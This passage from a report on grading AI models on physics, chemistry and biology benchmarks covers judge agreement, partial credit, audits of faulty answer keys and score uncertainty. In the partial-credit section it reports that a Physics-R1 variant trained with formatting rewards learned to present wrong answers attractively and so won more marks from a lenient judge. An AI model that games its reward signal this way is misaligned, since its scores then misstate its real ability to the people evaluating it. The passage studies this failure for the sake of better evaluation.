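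Physics-R1 beat the model it was trained from on every benchmark under both judges, as Yang emphasizes, but its improvement on PhysReason shrank from 8.3 points to 2.8 when the judge changed.

High agreement can also mean less than it seems to. On 50 PhysOlym-A answers, Claude and GPT-4o gave the same verdict 88% of the time. Claude accepted only 8% of the answers and GPT-4o 16%, so two judges giving verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 79% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges fill:

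$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.79}{1-0.79}\approx 0.44,$$

using unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies used different methods. Zhao and colleagues tuned their judges to match people and compared exam totals, while the other two studies compared one judge with another without tuning either to a shared set of human marks. The medalist study also used two closely related judges and official rubrics that divide each exam into small, well-defined decisions. By contrast, Qwen marked even the PhysOlym-A answers that have no usable reference solution.

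PhysReason counts a problem as correct only if the judge accepts every part, which magnifies differences between judges. If one judge accepts 70% of parts and another 85%, and the verdicts are independent, a three-part problem passes 34% of the time with the first judge and 61% with the second. OlympiadBench needs only one verdict per problem, and changing the judge there moved scores by at most 8 points.

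The close agreement between judges in ScienceArena is probably not mainly due to their being related models. When six judges from five developers marked the same answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash to the 2026 exams, their average totals ranged from 27.8 to 29.8 out of 30 in physics and from 54.4 to 57.1 out of 60 in chemistry. However, those answers were nearly perfect and left little room for disagreement, so weaker answers would test the judges' agreement harder.

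### Partial credit

When GPT-5 misread a graph on the 2025 physics olympiad, the medalists grading its answers still gave it 0.3 of the 0.5 points because its theory was correct. They also gave it some credit on drawing tasks when it described the correct picture unambiguously in words.

In a multi-part problem, the grader also has to decide how to mark answers that depend on an earlier mistake. Suppose part (a) asks how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres, and part (b) asks for its speed on landing. With gravity at 10 m/s², the answers are $t=\sqrt{2h/g}=2$ s and $v=gt=20$ m/s. A model that omits the factor of 2 gets 1.4 s for part (a), then correctly multiplies that time by $g$ to get 14 m/s for part (b). A grader that checks only final answers gives no marks for either part. Under an *error carried forward* rule, the model loses marks in part (a) but earns full marks in part (b).

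ScienceArena gives this credit only when the earlier result is definite and makes sense in itself, and the later work follows from it. A vague description of a molecule doesn't qualify, because the marker can't check what should follow. The marker must also watch for mistakes that make the next part easier. If an answer wrongly states that there is no friction, it shouldn't earn full marks for calculating that friction removes no energy.

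Yang found that giving partial credit for each correct part of an answer produced scores 4 to 17 points higher than requiring every part to be right. Both measures are reasonable, but scores from one aren't comparable with scores from the other.

Scores also depend on what earns credit in training. Yang trained a second version of Physics-R1 with small added rewards for a boxed answer, recognisable units and readable fractions. In a worked example, an answer of 42 newtons could earn 0.45 points out of 1 from these rewards, although the right answer was 19.6. With Claude as judge, this version scored 23.3% on PhysReason, while the version trained only on right and wrong answers scored 32.2%. With Qwen as judge, the version with added rewards scored slightly higher, at 53.5% against 51.9%. Yang concludes that the added rewards taught the model to present answers well without getting the physics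 right, and explains the reversal by saying that a lenient judge accepts well-presented near misses. That explanation is plausible, and a physicist could test it by marking a sample of the disputed answers.

### Setting up a grader

1. *Start with the simplest grader that fits the answer.* Use a key for letters and a tolerance for numbers, and save LLM judges for answers that rules can't handle.
2. *Test it on answers with known marks.* Write each reference answer in several equivalent forms, and add near misses such as a wrong sign or a missing factor of 2. A test like this could have caught the rope problem before any model took the benchmark.
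3. *Have experts mark a sample.* Include every model, subject and level, and hide the models' names. Use part of the sample to adjust the judge and keep the rest for the final check. If the judge agrees with the experts on 95% of 200 held-back answers, the margin of error is about 3 points.
4. *Measure the judge's mistakes for each model.* If a judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of right ones, a reported score $q$ corresponds to a true score of about $(q-f)/(1-f-m)$. For example, with $q$ = 52%, $f$ = 30% and $m$ = 5%, the true score is about 34%. Using one value of $f$ for all models would miss the kind of reversal that Yang found.
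5. *Fix the judge and publish it.* Give the exact model version, instructions, tolerance and individual verdicts, and explain how failed judgements count. For two training runs of Physics-R1, Yang counted partial answers and answers the judge couldn't assess as wrong. These made up 43% and 39% of the records, so the published scores of 25.0% and 28.2% are lower bounds.
6. *Report strict and lenient scores.* Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.7% on PhysOlym-A by fixed rules and 33.4% with an LLM judge. The strict score is especially useful here because the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. If two models change places between the strict and lenient scores, treat their order as undecided until an expert has marked the answers on which the graders disagree.

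## Checking the answer key

A perfect grader still rejects right answers if the reference answer is wrong. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is about four distant stars, which two observers in relative motion see at different angles. The question asks for

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}},$$

where $\theta_{14}$ is the angle between stars 1 and 4 for the second observer, and $\theta_{34}$ the angle between stars 3 and 4. The reference answer was $-\sqrt{2}$. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, and anyone could have rejected this answer without knowing any relativity. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct value, $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. The reference solution contains the right formula, followed by a slip in the final arithmetic.

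### The audit of six physics benchmarks

The star question comes from a September 2026 audit by Ansari and colleagues, most of them physicists at Yale University. They sorted the errors they found into three classes. A *benchmark error* is a defect in the question or the reference answer. A *grader error* occurs when the question and reference answer are sound but the grader rejects a correct answer from the model, as with the rope-tension problem. A *model error* is a wrong answer from the model.

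| Benchmark | All errors | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| All six | 308 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The bottom row combines two kinds of review. On the first four benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Of these failures, 57% were benchmark errors, 38% grader errors and 5% model errors. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, so some of the 51 benchmark errors there may not have lowered its score.

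Some faults are obvious omissions, as in a PRISM-Physics question that asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. Other faults take some physics to spot. A UGPhysics question asks whether a lightly damped oscillator can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than a critically damped one. The reference answer is no, presumably because critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting. But the question only asks about reaching the position, and an oscillator that overshoots can get there first.

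### Repairing a question

The reviewers dropped faulty questions from the first four benchmarks, but repaired those in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark where they could. One CritPt challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet in which each spin interacts with each of its three neighbours along a different axis. With all three interaction strengths set to 1, the solver must find how many ground states a small lattice has, how many of them belong to a certain class, and the ground-state energy to three decimal places.

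The original text never writes out the formula for the energy, and physicists describe spins in two ways. *Pauli matrices*, written $\sigma$, have the values ±1, while *spin operators*, written $S$, are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two spins together, so

$$S_iS_j=\frac{\sigma_i}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_j}{2}=\frac{1}{4}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

With the same strength of 1, the energy is therefore four times as large in one convention as in the other. The reviewer added the missing formula. In compact form, it is

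$$H=-\sum_{a\,\in\,\{x,y,z\}}\ \sum_{\text{pairs on }a}\sigma_i^a\sigma_j^a,$$

where $a$ stands for each of the three axes in turn, and the inner sum runs over the neighbouring pairs that interact along that axis. The rest of the question stayed the same. Multiplying every energy by four doesn't change the number of ground states, so a model that had chosen the other convention could count the states correctly and still get the energy wrong.

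This repair doesn't help the solver with the physics, but others come closer to giving a hint. In one CMT-Benchmark question, the solver has to pick the true statements from four about a quantum magnet. One is that the magnet has a symmetry-breaking transition, which is true only if a certain magnetic field is zero. The repair added this condition to the statement, so the solver no longer has to notice it. The repair also changed the reference answer from statements a and c to a, b and c. GPT-5.6-Sol answered a and b to the original question and all three to the repaired one.

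### Where the higher scores come from

These are GPT-5.6-Sol's scores before and after the audit. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average number of questions the model got right in one pass through the set.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 27 → 79 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 |
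| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 76 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 96 → 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 31 → 43 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 23 → 47 |

On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, the model got slightly fewer questions right after the audit, but its scores rose because the reviewers removed questions it had failed. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but it makes the corrected scores depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. The procedure also favoured the model. Nobody reviewed the 104 HLE-Physics questions on which the grader had accepted its answer, so any faulty ones among them stayed in the set.

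The reviewers on these four benchmarks had the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review as well as the question and the reference solution, so their check was not blind. A fluent derivation can easily persuade a reader that the reference solution is wrong, particularly if another AI has already endorsed the derivation.

Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on how to classify 56, which a third review settled. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault. In 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not, and 13 of these were HLE-Physics questions. If all 13 were model errors, GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected score would be about 71% instead of 78.7%, still far above 47.3%. This calculation doesn't cover cases in which both reviewers made the same mistake.

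Other models' scores support the finding that many of the removed questions were faulty. Only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures determined which questions the students reviewed, but after the removals Claude Fable 5's score on HLE-Physics also rose, from 47.0% to 75.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 41.0% to 64.9%. The support is limited because all three models would also tend to fail questions that were sound but very hard.

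On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the improvement came from replacing rule-based graders with an LLM judge. The hand review supports the judge's higher scores. Of the 87 questions that remained on PHYBench, the old grader had accepted answers to 44, and the students found right answers to another 40 among its rejections, for a total of 84, or 97%. With the new judge, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 95% at least once in four attempts.

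CMT-Benchmark provides the cleanest comparison. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The team asked them to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, and used the same grader before and after the review. But each question had only one reviewer, and the repairs could have made some questions easier.

### Why CritPt reached 82.6% before any repair

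Rewording the questions accounted for little of the 55-point rise in the CritPt score. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% with the original wording on the 56 challenges that the specialists reviewed. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 32.3% and 82.6% to differences in evaluation, of which there were at least three.

The first is the choice of questions, since the team left out the 14 challenges for which it lacked specialists. This can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if the model had failed all 14 in the original test, leaving them out would have raised its score from 32.3% to about 40%.

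Tools could account for more of the increase. The 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran the original CritPt without an agent harness, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. For the corrected score, GPT-5.6-Sol used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with tools enabled. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% without tools in either test.

That leaves the reference answers and the grader. CritPt's official answers are private, so the specialists derived their own, and an LLM judge compared the models' replies with them. The official grader may well have rejected correct answers, as PHYBench's did, but it reports only total scores, so Ansari and colleagues couldn't identify specific cases. Some of the new reference answers may also be wrong. Reviewers could use AI tools, and if a tool led a reviewer to make the same mistake as a model, the judge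 would count the model's wrong answer as correct.

GPT-5.6-Sol's 82.6% also suggests that many of the wording faults were mild. That score is about 46 of the 56 challenges, but only 35 of the 56 had sound wording. The model must therefore have solved at least 11 of the 21 faulty challenges as written, presumably by making the same assumptions as the reviewer.

Anthropic commissioned its own corrections, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the resulting test, CritPt-Corrected. Ansari and colleagues report that the experts corrected 31 problem statements and that Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected set. The corrections are useful support from a separate group of experts, though Anthropic was testing its own model on a set it had corrected.

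### Three checks of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's chemistry and biology questions. Its reviewers, working with an AI agent, found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

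An answer that contradicts the literature isn't necessarily wrong, since published papers also contain mistakes. HLE's organisers responded with their own check in a revised version of their paper. On a health-focused subset, their experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Both figures are lower than 29%, but still high for an answer key.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several leading models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 after two expert teams had independently proposed repairs, and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain.

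The faulty share of HLE may be smaller than 73%, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and some of the uncertain questions may be sound. The scores give a better idea of how many faults matter. Here, "revised questions" are those whose text or answer changed, and all the results are for questions without images.

| Model | All questions | Revised questions |
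|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

If only the revised questions contributed to the overall gain, their share of the set is the overall gain divided by the gain on those questions. For GPT-5.2, that is 9.9 points divided by 38.1, or 26%. The estimates for the other models are between 26% and 29%. So roughly a quarter of the text-only items had a fault in the question or answer that Zhai and colleagues thought worth correcting.

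The repaired questions may have become too easy. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% on the rest. Some of the rest are probably still faulty, which would lower the second score. The repairs may also favour answers that language models tend to give, because the experts could consult model outputs while making the repairs. Most of the team works for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, so a check by people with no model in the comparison would be valuable.

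### Revised versions

CritPt's developers have released a second version. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* describes it as a revised dataset but doesn't list the changes. Models taking the new version can run code in an offline environment, while Artificial Analysis tests them on the original without such tools, so a difference between a model's scores on the two versions could come from the revisions, the tools or both. The best score on the original is still only 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model has not gotten much beyond GPT-5.6-Sol's 32.3%, as one would expect if errors in the answers or grader limited the score.

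HLE-Diamond is harder to assess, because Artificial Analysis's description of it as a refined and updated set doesn't show how many faulty questions were removed or repaired, or whether the set's makers chose questions by looking at which ones models failed. The set has 1,000 questions, 272 of which include an image. HLE's organisers had already changed the exam once before its final release. According to Scale AI, they replaced some of the questions they removed with others from a backup pool.

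### Faulty tests for scientific code

Answer keys can also fail when the answer is a program. In SciCode, a set of research problems each divided into steps, the model writes code and a program checks the results. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed SciCode's 65 test problems in *SciCode-Verified* and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 could cause the checker to reject a correct solution, and 150 of those 192 required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to detect.

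The most common scientific defect was an unstated convention like the one in the Kitaev challenge (77 cases). Another defect was a wrong reference answer (33 cases). In 22 cases the test depended on random numbers. For example, a simulation of a helium atom passed only if it used a particular random sequence, even though a correct simulation can use any. Some tests required agreement to within one part in 10¹⁵, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can reliably provide.

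Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the defects they had found in the others. They tested twelve models on the remaining 64 problems before and after the corrections. Scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Scores on whole problems rose more, from 9–27% to 69–92%, because a model has to pass every step to get credit for a problem.

The defects had also hidden differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 all solved 23.4% of the original problems. After the repairs, they solved 92.2%, 81.2% and 76.6%. Most of these results come from single runs, so small gaps could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of seven problems over Claude Fable 5 is less likely to be.

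For four models, Hu and colleagues traced each of the 164 newly passed steps to a recorded correction, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the gains. They also tightened eight tests that had been too lenient. However, all the reviewers co-wrote the paper, and some repairs told the model which convention to use. The team maintains that the problems are as difficult as before, but nobody outside it has tested this.

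### Why hard sets collect errors

The HLE paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describes the benchmark's solutions as unambiguous and easy to verify. But questions this specialised are difficult to check because few people can judge them. The Decoder reports that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. Prizes for questions that models fail can also reward faulty questions.

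Keeping only the questions that a model fails concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of them faulty, and the model fails 95% of the faulty ones because its answer rarely matches a wrong reference. The share of faulty questions in the final set then depends on how many of the 950 sound questions the model can solve.

| Sound questions solved | Faulty questions kept | Sound questions kept | Faulty share of the final set |
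|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.5 | 190 | 20% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |

The candidates are equally good in all three rows, yet the final set gets worse as the model gets better. If a share $q$ of the candidates is faulty, and the model fails a share $d$ of the faulty questions and solves a share $s$ of the sound ones, the faulty share of the final set is

$$\frac{qd}{qd+(1-q)(1-s)}.$$

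The 95% failure rate fits questions with wrong reference answers better than it fits vaguely worded ones. On CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol received credit for an average of 30.5 questions before the repairs, although only 20 were sound, so it must have received credit for at least a third of the faulty ones. If a model fails only 65% of the faulty candidates, the first two shares in the table fall to 15% and 41%.

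The audit results are consistent with this effect. CMT-Benchmark kept only problems that four models had failed, and reviewers found fault with 60% of them. HLE also filtered its questions against models, and at least 43% of its text-only physics questions were faulty. CritPt's writers tried not to select on one model's failures, and its figure was 38%. That figure covers only faults in the wording, because the reviewers couldn't see the official answers, so the true share may be higher.

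The same calculation applies when a much stronger model takes an old benchmark. The model solves nearly all the sound questions, so the faulty ones make up a larger share of its failures than they did for weaker models.

### A procedure for checking an answer key

1. Start with a random sample that includes questions models get right as well as ones they get wrong. If 5 of 100 are faulty, the rate in the whole set is probably between 2% and 11%, which helps in deciding whether to check every question.
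2. Ask a specialist to solve each question without seeing the reference answer, any model's answer or an AI review. The specialist should write down every assumption the question left open, including units, signs and conventions.
3. Compare the result with the reference. If they differ, ask a second specialist to solve the question blind before anyone decides which answer is right.
4. Only then look at the models' answers. Several strong models agreeing on an answer that differs from the reference is a good reason for another check, but they may all have learned the same mistake.
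5. Record whether the fault is in the question, the reference answer or the grader. Keep unresolved questions in a separate group, as Zhai and colleagues did, instead of forcing a verdict.
6. Change as little as possible when repairing a question, and ask someone who hasn't seen the answer whether the new wording gives a hint. Run the same models on both versions with the same tools and grader.
7. Publish the changes and give the new version its own number. Report scores on the original set, on the questions that stayed the same and on the repaired set, with the number of questions in each.

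## What results show by level and subject

### How much a score can bear

Even with a sound answer key and a fair grader, a score depends on which questions the builder happened to include. The *standard error* estimates how much the score would typically vary if the builder drew another set of the same size from the same source. If a model answers a share $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the standard error is

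$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

GPT-5.2 scored 25% on the 60 questions of FrontierScience's Research level. The standard error of that score is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75/60}$, or about 5.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 14% to 36%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

Wang and colleagues averaged 30 attempts at each Research question, which removes most of the random variation in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The standard error for GPT-5.2 is somewhere between about 1 point, if it had a 25% chance on every question, and 5.6 points, if it always solved the same 15 questions and never the other 45.

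The formula doesn't suit exams with partial marks or linked subparts. A tester can instead use a *bootstrap*, drawing problems at random from the exam, with replacement, until the sample has as many problems as the exam, and then recalculating the score. Suppose a model earns 10, 9 and 5 points on three ten-point problems, or 80% overall. One sample might contain the first problem twice and the third once (83%), and another might contain the third problem three times (50%). The tester repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

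Zhao and colleagues did this 10,000 times for four of the 2026 exams in ScienceArena, keeping the subparts of each problem together. GPT-5.5 scored 93.3%, with an interval of 91.0% to 95.9%. The interval covers only the choice of problems, so differences between runs or judges would add to the uncertainty.

### Course, olympiad and research questions

GPT-5.2's launch scores on FrontierScience in December 2025 were 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research, a gap of 52 points. The standard error of that gap is about 7 points, so chance can't explain it, though the different formats might explain part of it. Less reasoning lowered the scores to 67.5% and 18% but left the gap about the same. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 several times, so these scores are out of date.

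Physics allows a better comparison because Ansari and colleagues tested the same models on question sets from different levels, both before and after experts dealt with the faulty questions and grading.

| Model | Course (UGPhysics) | Up to olympiad (PHYBench) | Research (CritPt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83.0% → 92.1% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.3% → 87.8% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 28.6% → 78.2% |
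| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% → 90.9% | 46.5% → 89.9% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

Before the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored lower on PHYBench than on CritPt, even though CritPt is the harder benchmark. After the corrections, all three models did about equally well on the course and olympiad-style questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's gap between course and research questions shrank from 51 points to 5, which is within one standard error of zero.

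Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap only halved, to 36 points, which is still far too large to be due to chance. Some of the remaining gap may exist because Gemini had no tools on the corrected CritPt, while GPT-5.6-Sol did. CritPt is probably also harder than the other two sets, and the strongest models are now good enough that the difference no longer shows in their scores.

Some of GPT-5.6-Sol's remaining failures have little to do with advanced physics. One question asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams used in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals, giving 35/384 instead of 192.

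### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring fields much longer. Many are variations on the contributors' own papers, with a numerical answer that can't be guessed or looked up.

One problem asks for the Page time of a black string, an extended object related to a black hole. The Page time is roughly when the entropy of the escaping radiation stops growing. A solver has to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically while handling the points where they become singular. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

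GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex agent with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems for less than $3 each on average. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but each time the contributors found a mistake in their own solution and the model was right. The problem it failed, which no other model solved either, gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it.

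The usual standard error is unreliable for a score this close to 100%. A method designed for such cases gives a 95% interval of about 90% to nearly 100%.

Without web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 49 problems it had solved with access, and no others. If web access made no difference, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the drop could be chance. The small size of the drop is more surprising, since many of the problems rely on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the literature.

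The contributors tried to supply the hardest problems they could, but nobody filtered out the ones that models solved. Such filtering leaves a set with a higher share of faulty questions, so avoiding it makes the scores a fairer guide to how well models do the calculations that physicists need.

### From calculation to open research

A physicist reaches a well-defined calculation fairly late in a project, after choosing a theory, finding an interesting question and working out what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues can't quantify it, but in their experience current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard.

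Ansari and colleagues also tried several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of agents that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. As of September 2026, the agents had not fully solved any of them. One team's trial of a few problems is weak evidence about what other agents or later models could do. An open physics problem may lack the exact statement of what to prove that a mathematical conjecture has, which could partly explain the difference.

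The best measurement of the gap so far is *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole research projects. Its 56 tasks are based on projects that 42 physicists had carried out themselves, each of which had taken at least two weeks. An agent receives a short brief, like one a supervisor might give at the start, and has up to ten hours to choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. The agent passes only if its numbers satisfy every automatic test and an LLM judge finds that the work meets every essential requirement in the physicist's rubric.

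Five models took both this test and TheoPhysEval.

| Model | TheoPhysEval, with web access | FrontierPhysics, numbers only | FrontierPhysics, full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate of the 22 models tested, with 46 passes in 168 runs. Most of the drop from TheoPhysEval comes before anyone judges the paper, since even the two best models got all the numbers right in fewer than half their runs. The projects are longer than the TheoPhysEval problems and also leave the choice of method to the agent, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes to the drop.

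The published margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.7 points, which was calculated as if the 168 runs were independent. But the runs are three attempts at each of 56 tasks, and all 46 passes came from 25 tasks. When calculated by task, the margin is about 8 to 10 points, enough to make the order of the top two models uncertain.

Physicists also read all 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra at a slightly lower reasoning setting. They attributed 48% of the 143 original failures to a lack of rigour, 34% to poor physical intuition and 27% to weak use of the literature, with some runs in more than one group. A typical lapse in rigour was checking a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. The physicists also found nine runs marked as failures that should have passed, and correcting these raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

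A pass rate of 27% is harder to interpret. As a check on the rubrics, the judge marked the physicists' own papers and gave them 96% on average. This is some evidence that the judge is reliable, but the physicists had written the rubrics for their own projects, so their papers were bound to score well. Physicists who had never seen the projects might miss some of the same requirements, so their pass rate would be a better comparison.

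*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes SDE, a design that could help show where performance drops. It links each question to a research scenario within a particular project and also tests models on the open-ended project. If a model answers the linked questions but fails the project, it probably has trouble choosing and combining the steps.

### Biology, chemistry and physics against medalists

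Zhao and colleagues compared fourteen models with human contestants on the theory papers of three international olympiads.

| Olympiad | Gold cut-off | Best contestant | Best model | Models at gold level | Models above the best contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology 2023 (out of 453) | 354.7 | 395.4 | 431 | 8 | 7 |
| Physics 2025 (out of 30) | 23.4 | 29.2 | 29.45 | 6 | 1 |
| Chemistry 2025 (out of 60) | 36.6 | 57.1 | 48.95 | 8 | 0 |

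Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the fourteen models on all three exams. It beat the best physics contestant by only a quarter of a point, which is less than some models' scores vary from run to run, so it is fairer to call them level. All three exams were public before any of the models came out.

Biology is the closest to saturation, with a top score of 95%. The format helps models score well, because they can gain marks by guessing and elimination when answers are true-or-false choices, multiple-choice options or short entries that a program checks against a key. Even so, six of the fourteen models missed the gold cut-off.

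Models did best on biochemistry (91%) and worst on interpreting experimental data (64%). However, the second figure comes from just 14 graded answers, as many as a single question would produce if 14 models answered it. Models also struggled with experimental reasoning elsewhere. One question asks which of four guppy experiments tests each of four hypotheses about mate choice. Several strong models swapped two of the experiments, confusing a control for how active the males were with a control for the fish preferring one side of the tank.

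In chemistry, the main obstacle is the exact structure of molecules.

| Area of chemistry | Share of marks |
|---|---|
| Spectroscopy and other analysis | 86.6% |
| Physical chemistry | 78.4% |
| Organic structures | 71.8% |
| Inorganic and coordination chemistry | 56.8% |
| Stereochemistry | 34.7% |

*Stereochemistry* is the study of how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. One 2025 olympiad problem concerns an aldol reaction, which joins two molecules by a new bond between carbon atoms. In the standard picture, the reacting atoms briefly form a six-sided ring, and each attached group's position on the ring determines the shape of the product. Gemini 3.5 Flash explained the reaction fluently but treated one reactant as a simpler, generic molecule and put the groups in the wrong places. It scored 0 out of 15 for the ring and 0 out of 4 for the product.

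The stereochemistry figure is based on 187 graded answers to roughly 13 questions, so its exact value is uncertain. The models also received most of the chemistry exams as text and had to describe structures in words, while contestants could draw them. The format may explain some of the lost marks, but it wouldn't explain why Gemini used the wrong molecule.

Physics has no comparable weak area. Average scores range from 74% in thermodynamics to 84% in modern physics. Models typically fail by making a wrong assumption near the start, which makes the rest of the solution wrong. On the 2025 olympiad, GPT-5 wrote out detailed equations for a system of connected moving parts but missed that the total force had to stay constant. The medalists gave it no points for either of the two subparts involved.

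Ansari and colleagues found the same kind of error in GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model than GPT-5. On a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, all four of its attempts relied on the assumption that the fragments' centre of mass would follow the original path to the ground. This is true only until the first fragment lands. The ground then pushes on that fragment, so the landing positions no longer have to balance around the original target.

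### Why GPT-5.5 is both first and fifth

GPT-5.5 has the highest average on the four 2026 exams that Zhao and colleagues ran under their stricter rules, but ranks fifth across all thirteen.

| Model | Four 2026 exams | Other nine exams | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.5% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.6% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

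GPT-5.5 averaged 21 points higher on the four exams than on the other nine. Receiving the original question pages for the four, but only text for the nine, may have helped. It can't fully explain the gap, because DeepSeek V4 Flash received only text throughout and still averaged 18 points higher on the four. These exams were probably easier for many models, or the new rules were more lenient on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had less room to score higher on the four because it already did so well on the other nine.

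First place also depends heavily on one exam. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and both Gemini models in the table, scored 29.75 out of 30 on the international physics paper, and most models got nearly full marks on the American one. But on the Nordic-Baltic paper, GPT-5.5 scored 59.2 out of 72 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.3. That difference accounts for 3.4 points of GPT-5.5's 3.8-point lead in the average. The two models' bootstrap intervals also overlap.

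The average over thirteen exams is also biased, since seven are in physics, five in chemistry and only one in biology. Someone choosing a model for chemistry should look at the chemistry exams and ignore both rankings.

### Astronomy and the misplaced eclipse

*Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at International Astronomy & Astrophysics Olympiad* (Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the olympiad's exams from 2022 to 2025. Two former contestants who had since led national teams marked the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 85.6% on the theory papers. GPT-5 averaged 84.2% and beat the best student in three of the four years.

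Every model reached gold level every year, except for one silver. The models' ranks among the contestants are a better measure of their ability than the medals, because a gold medal in this competition requires 160% of the median score, and the median can be low. On the 2025 theory paper it was about 20%, so 31% was enough for gold, compared with 78% at that year's physics olympiad.

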